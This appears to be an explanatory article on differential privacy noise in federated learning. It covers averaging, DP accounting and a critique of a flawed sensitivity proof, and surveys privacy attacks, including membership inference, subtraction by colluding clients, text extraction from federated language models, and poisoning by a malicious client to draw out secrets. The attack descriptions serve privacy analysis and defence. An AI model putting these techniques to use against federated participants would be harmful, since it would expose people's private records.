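# Differentially private noise on the broadcast model in federated learning, and its cost to convergence

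## Federated training and differential privacy: the basics

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients. These can be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which averages the results and sends the average back. That average still depends on the clients' data, so anyone who receives it can try to work out what a single client's data contained. Differential privacy is a mathematical framework that limits how much they can learn. It works by adding random noise, which usually makes the trained model less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on how large the noise has to be and how often the server sends out a new average.

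### One round of federated averaging

For this purpose a model is a long vector of numbers, its parameters. Training means adjusting them to shrink a loss function, which measures the model's errors on data. The most common recipe is federated averaging (FedAvg), which proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to the clients. Client i starts from them, trains for a while on its own dataset D_i, ends up with parameters w_i of its own, and uploads those. The server then computes the weighted average

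w = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i = |D_i| / |D|,

where |D_i| is the number of records client i holds and |D| the number that all clients hold together. The new w goes out, and the next round begins. Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, set the process out in this form, and recent work such as *EIFL* (2026), a protocol for guarding the model against an untrusted server, still describes essentially the same cycle.

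Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and the model has a single parameter. After local training, their values are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5. The server computes 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4 and broadcasts the result. The largest hospital has 60% of the weight, so a change in its upload affects the broadcast six times as much as the same change at the smallest hospital.

A client sends its parameters to the server over the uplink. In many systems it instead sends the update, the difference between w_i and the model the client started from. The server sends the broadcast model, the same averaged vector for every client, back over the downlink. Often only some clients take part in a given round. Phones, for instance, typically join only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey written mostly at Google (Ponomareva,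 Xu and colleagues, 2025).

### Who receives the broadcast model

Clients need the broadcast model in order to train. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a malicious client can inspect every model the server sends in the rounds it joins, and can also tamper with training. A milder adversary follows the protocol and only inspects the models it receives. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a well-behaved server and such "honest-but-curious" clients, who try to reconstruct other participants' data.

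An eavesdropper on the downlink may also receive the broadcast model, and this is the adversary that mainly concerned Wei and colleagues. They assume an honest server and consider the uplink safer because the server can keep moving a client's upload to a different time slot or frequency band, whereas a broadcast goes to everyone. Over T rounds, they therefore count at most L exposures of any client's upload, where L ≤ T, but T exposures of the averaged model. The radio argument is weaker on the ordinary internet, where each client can download over its own encrypted connection. The count of T still holds there, because a client that takes part in every round receives every broadcast.

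Engineers and analysts who use the results of training may see a whole sequence of models, sometimes from several training runs. The final model may go to hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who fully controls one of those devices can read the model's parameters directly.

Encrypting the channel protects against the eavesdropper but no one else on this list, since a client must decrypt the model to train it. More advanced cryptography has the same limitation. *BlindFL* (2025) uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server average the uploads without reading them, but still treats malicious clients as a separate problem that the encryption does not solve. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the uploads, also leaves the broadcast as informative as before. With two clients, each knows its own upload and the average, so if it also knows the averaging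 weights, it can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's parameters exactly.

*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (CDEI, 2024), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, separates input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which limits what the trained model reveals. Perfect input privacy would not be enough, because attackers have extracted training data from finished models alone. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a briefing that the European Union (2025) published for its data protection supervisor and Spain's data protection agency, similarly warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous.

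### The definition of differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something, here the broadcast model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they differ in one unit, such as one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

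When ε and δ are small, the output looks nearly the same whether or not the data contain a given unit. The bound holds for the worst pair of datasets and against an attacker who knows everything except that unit.

Whom the guarantee protects depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Under record-level DP, they differ in a single record. Wei and colleagues use this definition, with datasets of equal size. Under client-level DP, which many papers call user-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in all of one client's data. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the client-level definition to everything the server publishes throughout training, which is the natural reading when the threat comes from clients watching each round.

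A record-level guarantee also protects a client with many records, but the protection weakens as the number of records grows, which is why *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) favors the client-level version wherever the data belong to a person. For a client with k records, ε is multiplied by roughly k, and δ grows as well. A record-level ε of 0.1 allows probabilities to shift by a factor of about 1.1. For someone with 50 records, ε becomes 5 and the factor rises to about 148.

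For phones, the client is the obvious unit to protect. The choice is harder for hospitals, because hiding a whole hospital among a few dozen others takes a great deal of noise, and the people who need protection are the patients. Record-level DP protects them if each patient has only one record. Xiang and colleagues object that records in a specialised hospital tend to resemble one another, so noise scaled to hide a single record can still reveal the hospital's overall pattern. This objection is stronger if the hospital itself needs privacy than if only its patients do.

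A smaller choice is whether the guarantee also covers replacing one unit with another, or only adding or removing a unit. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a guarantee for replacement about twice as strong at the same ε, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

### Reading ε as a change in the odds

By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees an output multiplies their odds on a hypothesis by the ratio of the output's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if it is false. When δ = 0, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε.

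The oldest example of differential privacy is a 1965 survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions, which predates the theory and is described in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025). In the usual two-coin version, the respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads; on tails, a second coin picks the answer. The respondent therefore gives the true answer 75% of the time and the false one 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If an interviewer thought there was a 10% chance that the truth was "yes" (odds of 1 to 9), hearing "yes" raises that chance to 25% (odds of 3 to 9), but the respondent can still plausibly deny it. In federated learning, the broadcast model takes the place of the answer, and the question might be whether a given patient's record was in the training data.

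The cap applies to the worst-case output, and a typical output may reveal much less. Cyffers extends the survey to a choice among 3,790 emoji. At the same ε of ln 3, the response is wrong 99.92% of the time, and bringing the true answer back to 75% takes an ε of about 9.3. A large ε therefore does not necessarily mean that an attack will succeed, but the guarantee no longer rules one out. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below one strong and values below ten reasonable, yet at ε = 10 the cap is a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise an attacker's confidence from 1% to above 99%. Defending such a setting requires evidence of how real attacks perform.

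The parameter δ is roughly the probability that the cap fails. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would expose one person on average. Practitioners therefore usually set δ below one over the number of units.

### Sensitivity, clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

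To hide a unit, the noise must be large compared with the difference that unit can make. That difference is the sensitivity. If f is the quantity to release, its sensitivity is

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

the greatest distance, over all neighbouring pairs, that f can move. For a neural network nobody knows a useful bound in advance, since one strange dataset might push the parameters almost anywhere. Clipping imposes a bound. Fix a number C and replace each client's vector w_i by

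w_i / max(1, ‖w_i‖ / C).

Clipping leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at most C, and otherwise scales it down to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A smaller C requires less noise but discards more information.

With 100 equally weighted clients and C = 1, replacing one client's entire dataset changes its clipped vector by at most 2, the diameter of a ball of radius 1, so the average moves by at most 2/100 = 0.02. This is the client-level sensitivity for one round. Proving a smaller sensitivity for a single record requires a further argument about how far one record can move a trained model.

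The Gaussian mechanism adds to every parameter an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = cΔ/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For δ = 10⁻⁵, the constant c is about 4.84. With Δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, σ is about 0.19 per parameter. Many papers instead quote a noise multiplier, the standard deviation divided by C, which is about 19 here for noise measured on the sum of the 100 vectors. Because noise is added to every parameter, the noise vector in a model with 40,000 parameters has a length of about 39, compared with at most 1 for the clipped average. With 10,000 clients instead of 100, Δ falls to 0.0002 and the length of the noise vector to about 0.39, which is why larger groups of clients are preferred.

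*Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024), from the same UK series as the CDEI post, notes that larger models require more noise, which the arithmetic also explains. At a fixed C, the noise on each parameter stays the same as the model grows, but the length of the whole noise vector increases with the square root of the number of parameters.

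The formula applies only for ε below 1, the range given by both Ponomareva and colleagues and Wei and colleagues. Ponomareva and colleagues trace it to a theorem in Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Many practical systems use larger values of ε. The formula still produces a σ at ε = 8, but the theorem does not guarantee that this σ provides the stated level of privacy.

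### What happens after the release

Once the server has released a noised model, no computation on it can weaken the privacy guarantee unless that computation uses the protected data again. This property is called post-processing. To see why it holds, let g be any computation on the released model. The result of g lands in a given set exactly when the model lands in a corresponding set, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of every such set. The same argument holds if g uses random numbers or somebody else's data.

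Federated training relies on the post-processing property of differential privacy at every step. Suppose client A took part in the first round and the server broadcast the noised average. Client B can download that average, train on B's own records for any number of steps, and upload the result without weakening A's privacy guarantee. An analyst's attempt to filter out the noise doesn't weaken it either, and neither does using the model on a million phones.

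B's upload, however, contains new information about B's records, so the next broadcast needs noise to protect B. The same is true of A if A trains again in the second round, because the server then releases something newly computed from A's data. The guarantee covers only the noisy broadcast, so someone who intercepts A's upload before any noise is added learns as much from it as if the broadcast had no noise. Privacy loss also accumulates over repeated releases, so a client that takes part in a hundred rounds has a weaker guarantee at the end than after the first.

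## What the broadcast model reveals about participants

The subtraction that exposes the other client in a federation of two also works in larger ones, though it reveals less. With N clients of equal weight, client 1 can multiply the broadcast w by N and take away its own parameters:

N·w − w₁ = w₂ + … + w_N,

the exact sum of the other clients' parameters. Unequal weights are no obstacle to a client that knows its own weight p₁, because (w − p₁w₁)/(1 − p₁) is the weighted average of everyone else.

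In the example of the three hospitals whose parameters averaged 1.4, the smallest uploaded 2.0 with a weight of 0.1, so it can work out that the other two average (1.4 − 0.2)/0.9 ≈ 1.33. The middle hospital uploaded 1.0 with a weight of 0.3. If these two hospitals share their figures, they can compute the largest hospital's exact upload, (1.4 − 0.2 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.5. With any number of clients, all but one can always collude to recover the remaining client's upload in this way.

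*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same subtraction as a step towards sabotage. Near the end of training, updates hardly change between rounds, so a client that knows the others' last combined contribution can predict the next one. It can then upload an update that cancels the predicted contribution and replaces the average with a model of its choice. A client that only wants to spy can stop after the subtraction without being noticed.

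### Differences between successive broadcasts

An observer with no upload of its own can still subtract one broadcast from the next. If w_t is the broadcast after round t and w_{i,t} is what client i uploaded in that round, then

w_t − w_{t−1} = Σ p_i (w_{i,t} − w_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the clients that took part and their weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the round's aggregate update. It makes no difference to this observer whether clients upload parameters or updates, since the broadcasts give away the combined update either way.

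In the simplest form of federated training, each client takes a single gradient step per round. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The change from one broadcast to the next is therefore −η times the average gradient, where η is the step size. Suppose two equally weighted clients train a one-parameter model with η = 0.1, and the broadcast moves from 1.40 to 1.34. The average gradient was 0.6, so a client whose own gradient was 0.2 can work out that the other's was 1.0.

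In a federation of two, each client can recover the other's gradient by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the broadcast model. This leak is serious because the most powerful attacks on federated learning work from one client's gradient, which researchers usually assume only the server can see. With more clients, subtraction yields only a blend of the others' gradients, and an attacker has to determine whether it retains any trace of a single record.

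### Why a model treats its training records differently

Most attempts to measure such traces use membership inference, in which an attacker is given a record and has to decide whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient was diagnosed with that disease.

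The attack works because training lowers the loss on the records it uses, and a large model has enough parameters to fit details specific to those records as well as patterns they share with other data. A low loss on a record is therefore a sign that the model was trained on it. So is a small gradient, since training adjusts the parameters until changing them further would barely lower the loss on its records. A client in federated learning can compute this gradient because it receives the parameters, whereas someone who can only query the model cannot.

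An easy record can have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss in a single snapshot doesn't settle whether the record was in the training data. A series of snapshots helps, because the loss on training records tends to keep falling after the model has stopped improving on new data. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tracked average losses in an image classifier that ten clients trained together, and found that the gap between training images and other images widened markedly after about 60 rounds.

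### The 2018 experiments with two to five participants

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, ran the classic test of this attack in federated learning. They built a neural network that took the target model's output, loss, internal activations and gradients for a given record and estimated the probability that the record was in the training data. It processed five snapshots from different points in training together, so it could detect changes over time. For the image experiments, they trained the attack network on 15,000 images known to be in the training data and 5,000 known not to be, which assumes an attacker with a lot of prior knowledge.

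Four participants trained each model. In one set of experiments, the attacker was a participant, who saw only the averages and tried to tell whether any other participant had trained on a given record. In another, the attacker was the server, which saw every upload and attacked each participant separately.

Either attacker could be passive or active. An active participant slightly adjusts its parameters to increase the loss on the target record, then uploads the result. It then checks later broadcasts for a sharp drop in that loss, which occurs only if another participant holds the record and trains on it in the next round.

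The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data and model | Participant, passive | Participant, active | Server, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Texas hospital stays | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% |

Averaging lowered the attacker's score by 4 to 12 percentage points, but the averaged model still revealed a good deal about participants. The attack also worked better with later snapshots. On AlexNet, the passive server scored 57.4% with snapshots from the first 25 passes through the data and 85.1% with snapshots from passes 100 to 300.

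Nasr and colleagues also varied the number of participants. On AlexNet, the passive participant's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. Elsewhere they report 73.1% for what appears to be the same four-participant attack, and they do not explain the difference. The downward trend is clear enough, but gaps of three or four points between settings should not carry much weight.

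Two features of the image experiments probably made the attack easier. First, AlexNet was badly overfitted. A centrally trained version scored 99% on its training images and 44% on new ones. Second, the participants' data overlapped. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images and each of the four participants trained on 30,000, so the average image was in at least two participants' data and influenced the broadcast more than it would have with a single owner. The hospital and shopping data did not overlap, and the passive participant's accuracy on them stayed below 66%.

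### Newer attacks on image classifiers

Recent attacks often track a record's loss, or the model's confidence in its answer, from round to round. Bai and colleagues tested seven of these trajectory attacks on ten clients training on CIFAR-100, to benchmark their defence, CoFedMID. They measured each attack by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member; guessing gives 0.5. Without a defence, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.65 for one that tracks only the loss to 0.89 for SeqMIA, which feeds several such indicators into a neural network.

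These results are weak evidence about an attacker who sees only the broadcast. SeqMIA and both versions of FedMIA, another strong attack, use the clients' individual models. The test also favors attackers who see uploads, because they must decide whether a record belonged to one particular client, and 9,000 of the 10,000 non-members were images that other clients had trained on. If ten clients have similar data and all take part in every round, the averaged model should behave much the same on every client's images. An attacker with only the broadcast would then score about 0.5 against those 9,000 images and at most 1.0 against the other 1,000, which gives at most about 0.55 overall. All seven results are well above that.

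A further experiment comes closer to the broadcast by showing the attackers only the average over a group of clients. The groups that used the defence had two or five members. Without any defence, SeqMIA fell from 0.89 to 0.70 and the stronger version of FedMIA from 0.82 to 0.68, while the plain loss record stayed at 0.66. The more elaborate attacks evidently depended heavily on seeing individual models. An average over all ten clients would presumably reveal even less.

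*Res-MIA* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026), by contrast, requires only the outputs of the final global model. It assumes that a model's confidence on its training images depends partly on their fine detail. The attack reduces an image's resolution in five steps and records how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. A steep fall suggests that the image was in the training data. The score is the average fall per step, which depends only on the first and last confidence values because the intermediate ones cancel out.

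In a test on CIFAR-10, a simpler image dataset, the attack reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a simple threshold on the loss. Ten clients each held 5,000 separate images, and the model was about 85% accurate on new images. When the attack caught 80% of members, it wrongly flagged 19% of non-members, half the rate of the loss threshold. The AUC for each client's images ranged only from 0.86 to 0.89, so no client was noticeably safer than the rest.

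This result is much better for the attacker than the decline from two to five participants would suggest, partly because Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki ask only whether anyone trained on the image, which is an easier question than the one Bai and colleagues ask. The attack may also be fragile, since a smoother method of restoring the image size cut its AUC to 0.72, and one model on one dataset is thin evidence. Even so, having ten participants with separate data did not protect this model from an attacker who could only query it.

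### Language models

A language model can leak more directly, by writing out its training text. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only the global model after each round, which every ordinary client receives. Four clients fine-tuned Llama models of various sizes on Enron emails over 60 rounds, using each email only once.

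In one test, the attacker supplied the first 80% of an email and let the model finish it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the completion was a near-perfect match for 0.4% of emails in the first ten rounds and 1.6% in rounds 41 to 50. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. These shares are small, and the attacker must already have most of each email, but 1.6% of a million-email archive would be 16,000 emails.

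In a second test, the attacker sampled 30 texts per round from the model without a prompt. The closest tenth of these texts almost fully matched a training email. Guo and colleagues compared each text with the whole training set and kept the best match, so stock phrases could count as hits. However, the similarity did rise sharply after fine-tuning.

For each possible next word, the improved attack compares the word's probability under the current broadcast model with its probability under the previous one, and favors words whose probability has risen. A word from a client's email may still be unlikely after one round of training, but the increase in its probability reveals it. Using two snapshots instead of one raised leakage by about 10% on average when the attacker supplied no text, and by 21.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model when the attacker had part of the text.

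An attacker can extract personal details from the global model without already knowing part of the victim's text. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions that fine-tuned a model on Chinese court records. One institution, acting as the attacker, took the phrases that come just before names, addresses and similar details in its own files and used them to prompt the global model. It recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that were in a chosen victim's data but not in its own.

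That percentage is the share of the victim's information that appeared anywhere in the output. The attacker sampled 15 continuations for every prompt, producing a long list that mixed true details with invented ones and did not show which institution any of them came from. The list would still be alarming as a source of leads.

A client that tampers with training can learn far more about other participants. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious client out of ten trained only on samples designed to draw out 100 secrets that other clients held. The paper reports that between 83% and 100% of the secrets could then be extracted from the global model, for each of the eleven language models tested. Scores on six standard benchmarks barely changed, so the server would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

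Other attacks depend on the clients' uploads. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies training records with close to 100% accuracy from a single round. The method works because a layer's gradient is built from the model's internal representations of the records in the batch. If a record's representation lies almost entirely within the space that the gradient spans, the client probably trained on it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) recovers the text itself. Both studies assume a curious server that reads one client's gradients, and neither result carries over to a client that sees an average of many. In a federation of two clients that takes one gradient step per round, however, each client can recover the other's gradient by subtraction and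 use it in these attacks.

### Tracing a leak to a particular client

If the same clients take part in every round, the average always mixes their contributions in the same way, which makes it hard to tell whose data left a given trace. Picking different clients for each round removes some of that protection. Suppose each client's contribution is a single number that stays constant. Clients A and B together contribute 5 in one round, A and C contribute 4 in the next, and B and C contribute 3 in the one after. Solving these three equations gives A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1.

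Real updates are long vectors that change from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) keep the errors manageable by first training a detector on similar data of their own. The detector reduces an update to a single number indicating whether a target record contributed to it. This number is a weighted sum of the update's entries, so its value for the aggregate is the sum of its values for the clients. The attacker can then solve for one number per client without reconstructing whole updates.

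Kerkouche and colleagues ran simulations in which 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds. Five of the 50 held the target image, and the attack had to identify them. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of holders found. The attack scored 0.86 in one of the membership tests and 0.79 in another, whereas accusing all 50 clients would score about 0.18. The attack needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients.

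The conditions favored the attacker. Some of the simulated clients had only 25 images, so each image made up 4% of such a client's data. The attack became less accurate as clients held more images and as the number of clients grew. Most importantly, the attacker has to know who took part in each round. A server has that information, which is why the paper focuses mainly on servers that see only sums. A phone normally would not have it, but a hospital in a small consortium might, and if it also receives every broadcast, it can run the same calculation.

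### What limits the leak

More participants better protect each client's privacy, because each client's share of the average shrinks, and most of the evidence supports this. But the protection depends on the other participants being independent. An attacker who controls eight of ten clients can subtract their contributions and recover the average of the other two. In an open system, the attacker may be able to create those eight clients itself.

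Less overfitting also helps, but the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data is a poor guide to how much. Nasr and colleagues attacked two publicly available, centrally trained CIFAR-100 models with similar gaps: 16 percentage points for a ResNet and 18 for a DenseNet. Membership inference was 64.3% accurate on the ResNet and 74.3% on the DenseNet, even though the DenseNet classified new images more accurately (82%). They attributed the difference to the DenseNet's larger capacity, 25.6 million parameters compared with the ResNet's 1.7 million. The Llama models also leaked emails that they had trained on only once.

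Averages over many records can also hide the people most at risk. In Bai and colleagues' experiment on group averages, the attack using the plain loss record had an AUC of only 0.66. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, it still correctly identified 13% of members, and was close to conclusive for the owners of those records.

These figures describe particular attacks, and a better one can appear at any time. The model in the *Res-MIA* experiments would have looked considerably safer to someone who had tried only the loss threshold. Differential privacy caps the change in an attacker's odds for every attack, known or not. Under a record-level guarantee with δ = 0, someone who starts from even odds can guess membership correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73.1% at ε = 1. The second figure equals the accuracy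 the passive participant achieved against AlexNet with no noise, so even a guarantee that most practitioners would call strong does not rule out an attack that accurate.

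## Calculating the noise the server must add

The noise the server must add to guarantee a chosen ε depends on how far one record can move the broadcast model and how much noise the uploads already carry. Wei and colleagues derived a formula from these two quantities for their scheme, NbAFL ("noising before model aggregation federated learning"). Each client adds noise to its parameters before uploading them, and the server adds more only if the clients' noise is not enough for the broadcast. The reasoning behind the server's addition is sound, but the proof of how far one record can move a client's parameters contains an error. In the paper's experiment, the resulting noise could be more than a thousand times too small.

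### A round of NbAFL

Before training, the server sends the clients the initial parameters and the target values of ε and δ. In round t, client i looks for the parameters w that minimise

F_i(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖²,

where F_i is the average loss on the client's own records and w_{t−1} is the last broadcast. The second part, called the proximal term, penalises the client for moving away from the broadcast, and the constant μ sets how heavily. The client clips the resulting vector to length C, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_U to every parameter, and uploads it. The server averages the noisy uploads, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_D, and broadcasts the result. Training stops after T rounds.

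Wei and colleagues assume an eavesdropper who can intercept at most L of any client's uploads and all T broadcasts. They require the L uploads together to satisfy record-level (ε, δ)-DP, and separately require the same of the T broadcasts together.

### From one record to the noise on the broadcast

The calculation starts at the client. According to Wei and colleagues, replacing one of a client's |D_i| records moves its clipped parameters by at most 2C/|D_i|. The bound is largest for the client with the fewest records, m, so every client uses

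Δ_U = 2C/m.

For a single exposed upload, the Gaussian mechanism needs a standard deviation of cΔ_U/ε, where the constant c depends only on δ. If L uploads are exposed, each may use only a share ε/L of the privacy budget, which multiplies the noise by L:

σ_U = cLΔ_U/ε.

In the average, client i's parameters have weight p_i. A change of at most 2C/m in its upload therefore moves the average by at most 2Cp_i/m, which is the paper's Lemma 1. The client with the largest weight determines the noise. Since the weights add up to 1, the largest weight is smallest when all are equal, at p_i = 1/N. The sensitivity of the broadcast is then

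Δ_D = 2C/(mN),

and T broadcasts require a total noise of

σ_A = cTΔ_D/ε.

When each client's weight is proportional to its number of records, changing one record can move the average by the same amount whichever client holds it. Wei and colleagues' own figures therefore do not really support their conclusion that clients should ideally hold datasets of equal size. For three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records, Lemma 1 combines the largest weight, 0.6, with the smallest dataset, 100, and gives a sensitivity of 0.012C. But the hospital with a weight of 0.6 has 600 records, so by the paper's first formula, changing one record moves its upload by at most 2C/600 and the average by at most 0.002C. The other two hospitals give the same 0.002C. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* (2025) uses this tighter version and divides 2C by the total number of records behind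 the server.

### Why the clients' noise counts

Differential privacy against an eavesdropper on the downlink depends only on the probability distribution of what the server releases, so it doesn't matter whether the clients or the server generated the noise. When the server averages N uploads with equal weights, it also averages their noise. The sum of independent Gaussian noises is Gaussian, with variance equal to the sum of their variances. If the noise in each upload has standard deviation σ_U, the noise in the average therefore has standard deviation σ_U/√N before the server adds any.

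The server only has to supply the missing variance:

σ_D = √(σ_A² − σ_U²/N).

Substituting the two noise formulas gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

σ_D = 2cC√(T² − L²N)/(mNε) if T > L√N, and σ_D = 0 otherwise.

The condition depends on the number of clients, N, because the sensitivity of the average falls in proportion to 1/N, while the clients' averaged noise falls only in proportion to 1/√N. With enough clients, the noise that protects the uploads is more than enough to protect the broadcast. More rounds have the opposite effect because each broadcast gets a smaller share of ε.

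Counting the clients' noise toward the required total is safe only if the recipient cannot remove it. An eavesdropper on the downlink can't, but a participating client knows the noise it added and can subtract it. With 50 clients, this removes a fiftieth of the variance of the clients' noise. A large group of colluding clients could remove most of the clients' noise, leaving only the server's noise and that of the remaining clients.

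The two separate requirements also don't account for an eavesdropper who hears both uploads and broadcasts. The L intercepted uploads use up the full ε. The broadcasts from those rounds reveal nothing more about the client, because they combine an upload the eavesdropper already has with other clients' contributions. Each of the other T − L broadcasts adds ε/T, so the total is ε(2 − L/T), nearly twice the stated value when L is small relative to T.

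### A worked example with 50 clients

One of the paper's simulations used N = 50 clients, T = 25 rounds, δ = 0.01 and ε = 50. Suppose that the eavesdropper catches one upload per client, so L = 1. Then c = √(2 ln 125) ≈ 3.11. In units of C/m, each client adds noise of

σ_U = 3.11 × 2/50 ≈ 0.124,

which averaging over 50 clients reduces to about 0.018. The broadcast requires

σ_A = 3.11 × 25 × (2/50)/50 ≈ 0.062,

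so the server adds

σ_D = √(0.062² − 0.018²) ≈ 0.060.

The server supplies 92% of the variance here. Its share shrinks quickly if the eavesdropper catches more uploads, because each client then has to add more noise itself:

| Exposed uploads, L | Clients' averaged noise | Server's noise, σ_D | Total on the broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
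| 4 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |

All values are in units of C/m. At L = 1, the server could also avoid adding noise if training ended after seven rounds, since √50 ≈ 7.07.

The chosen ε and δ weaken the guarantee even if the sensitivity is right. The simulation trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, so δ = 0.01 is 600 times the usual limit of one over the number of records. Using 1/60,000 instead would raise c from 3.11 to 4.74 and the noise by about half. The formula for σ_A also divides ε among the broadcasts but not δ. Under the simple rule of adding up both, 25 broadcasts at δ = 0.01 have a combined δ of 0.25. (Simple addition overstates the loss from repeated Gaussian noise, and tighter accounting allows a smaller total.)

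The large ε is a more serious problem. The theorem behind the Gaussian formula covers only ε below 1, but the example uses ε = 2 for each broadcast and ε = 50 for the exposed upload. An exact calculation shows that the noise is still sufficient at ε = 2, but it is too small at ε = 50. If changing one record shifts the output by Δ, the output at the centre of one dataset's noise distribution is exp(Δ²/(2σ²)) times as likely under that dataset as under its neighbour. With σ = cΔ/ε, this ratio is exp(ε²/(2c²)), or about e^129 at ε = 50. The guarantee allows a ratio of at most e^50, which nearly every output would exceed.

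### The step that fails

The bound of 2C/|D_i| rests on one line of algebra. Write f_j for the loss on record j, and arg min for the parameters that minimise a function. Wei and colleagues define the client's trained parameters as the minimiser of its average loss, and then set

arg min (1/m) Σ f_j(w) = (1/m) Σ arg min f_j(w).

On the right-hand side, each record has its own best parameter vector, and the client averages these m vectors. If each has length at most C, replacing one record changes one vector by at most 2C and the average by at most 2C/m.

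The equation does hold in some cases. If a model has one parameter w and the loss on a record x is (w − x)², the best value for each record is x, and the best value overall is the mean of the records. But with the loss |w − x|, the best value overall is the median.

With C = 1 and five records, three equal to −1 and two equal to 1, the median is −1. Changing one record from −1 to 1 moves the median to 1, a distance of 2C. The mean of the per-record minimisers moves only from −0.2 to 0.2, a distance of 0.4, which is the 2C/m in the proof. Even with 1,201 records split almost evenly between −1 and 1, changing one record can move the median by 2, whereas 2C/m is about 0.0017. The loss in this example is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima, so the failure doesn't depend on the complications of neural networks.

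The second gap is that the proof requires every per-record minimiser to have length at most C, but the algorithm clips only the trained vector. For the squared loss, where the averaging step is correct, if four records equal 0 and a fifth changes from −100 to 100, the mean moves from −20 to 20. After clipping to C = 1, it moves from −1 to 1, which is again a change of 2C.

The right-hand side is often undefined for the classifier in the paper's simulations. The classifier uses cross-entropy loss, which falls towards zero as the model becomes more certain of the correct answer. A network that fits a single image can usually keep reducing this loss by making its parameters larger, so there is no minimiser to average. The proof also omits the proximal term, which is part of the algorithm.

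In *Comment on 'Federated Learning with Differential Privacy'*, Rajkumar, Goswami and colleagues (2022) objected that the paper's bounds do not hold for all loss functions, and they corrected the sensitivity and the noise. Talaei and Izadi (2024) later commented on the convergence theorem in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"* and kept the sensitivity at 2C/(mN).

### What clipping does prove

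Clipping the trained parameters guarantees only that two possible results are at most 2C apart. *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) proves this bound for a clipped local gradient in two lines, without using the number of records.

Dividing the sensitivity by the number of records requires clipping each example's gradient before summing. *DataGuard* (2026), a hardware design for private training, compares this with clipping only the gradient of the whole batch. Per-example clipping limits what any one example can contribute to the sum. If the system clips only the batch gradient, the sensitivity is 2C however many examples the batch contains.

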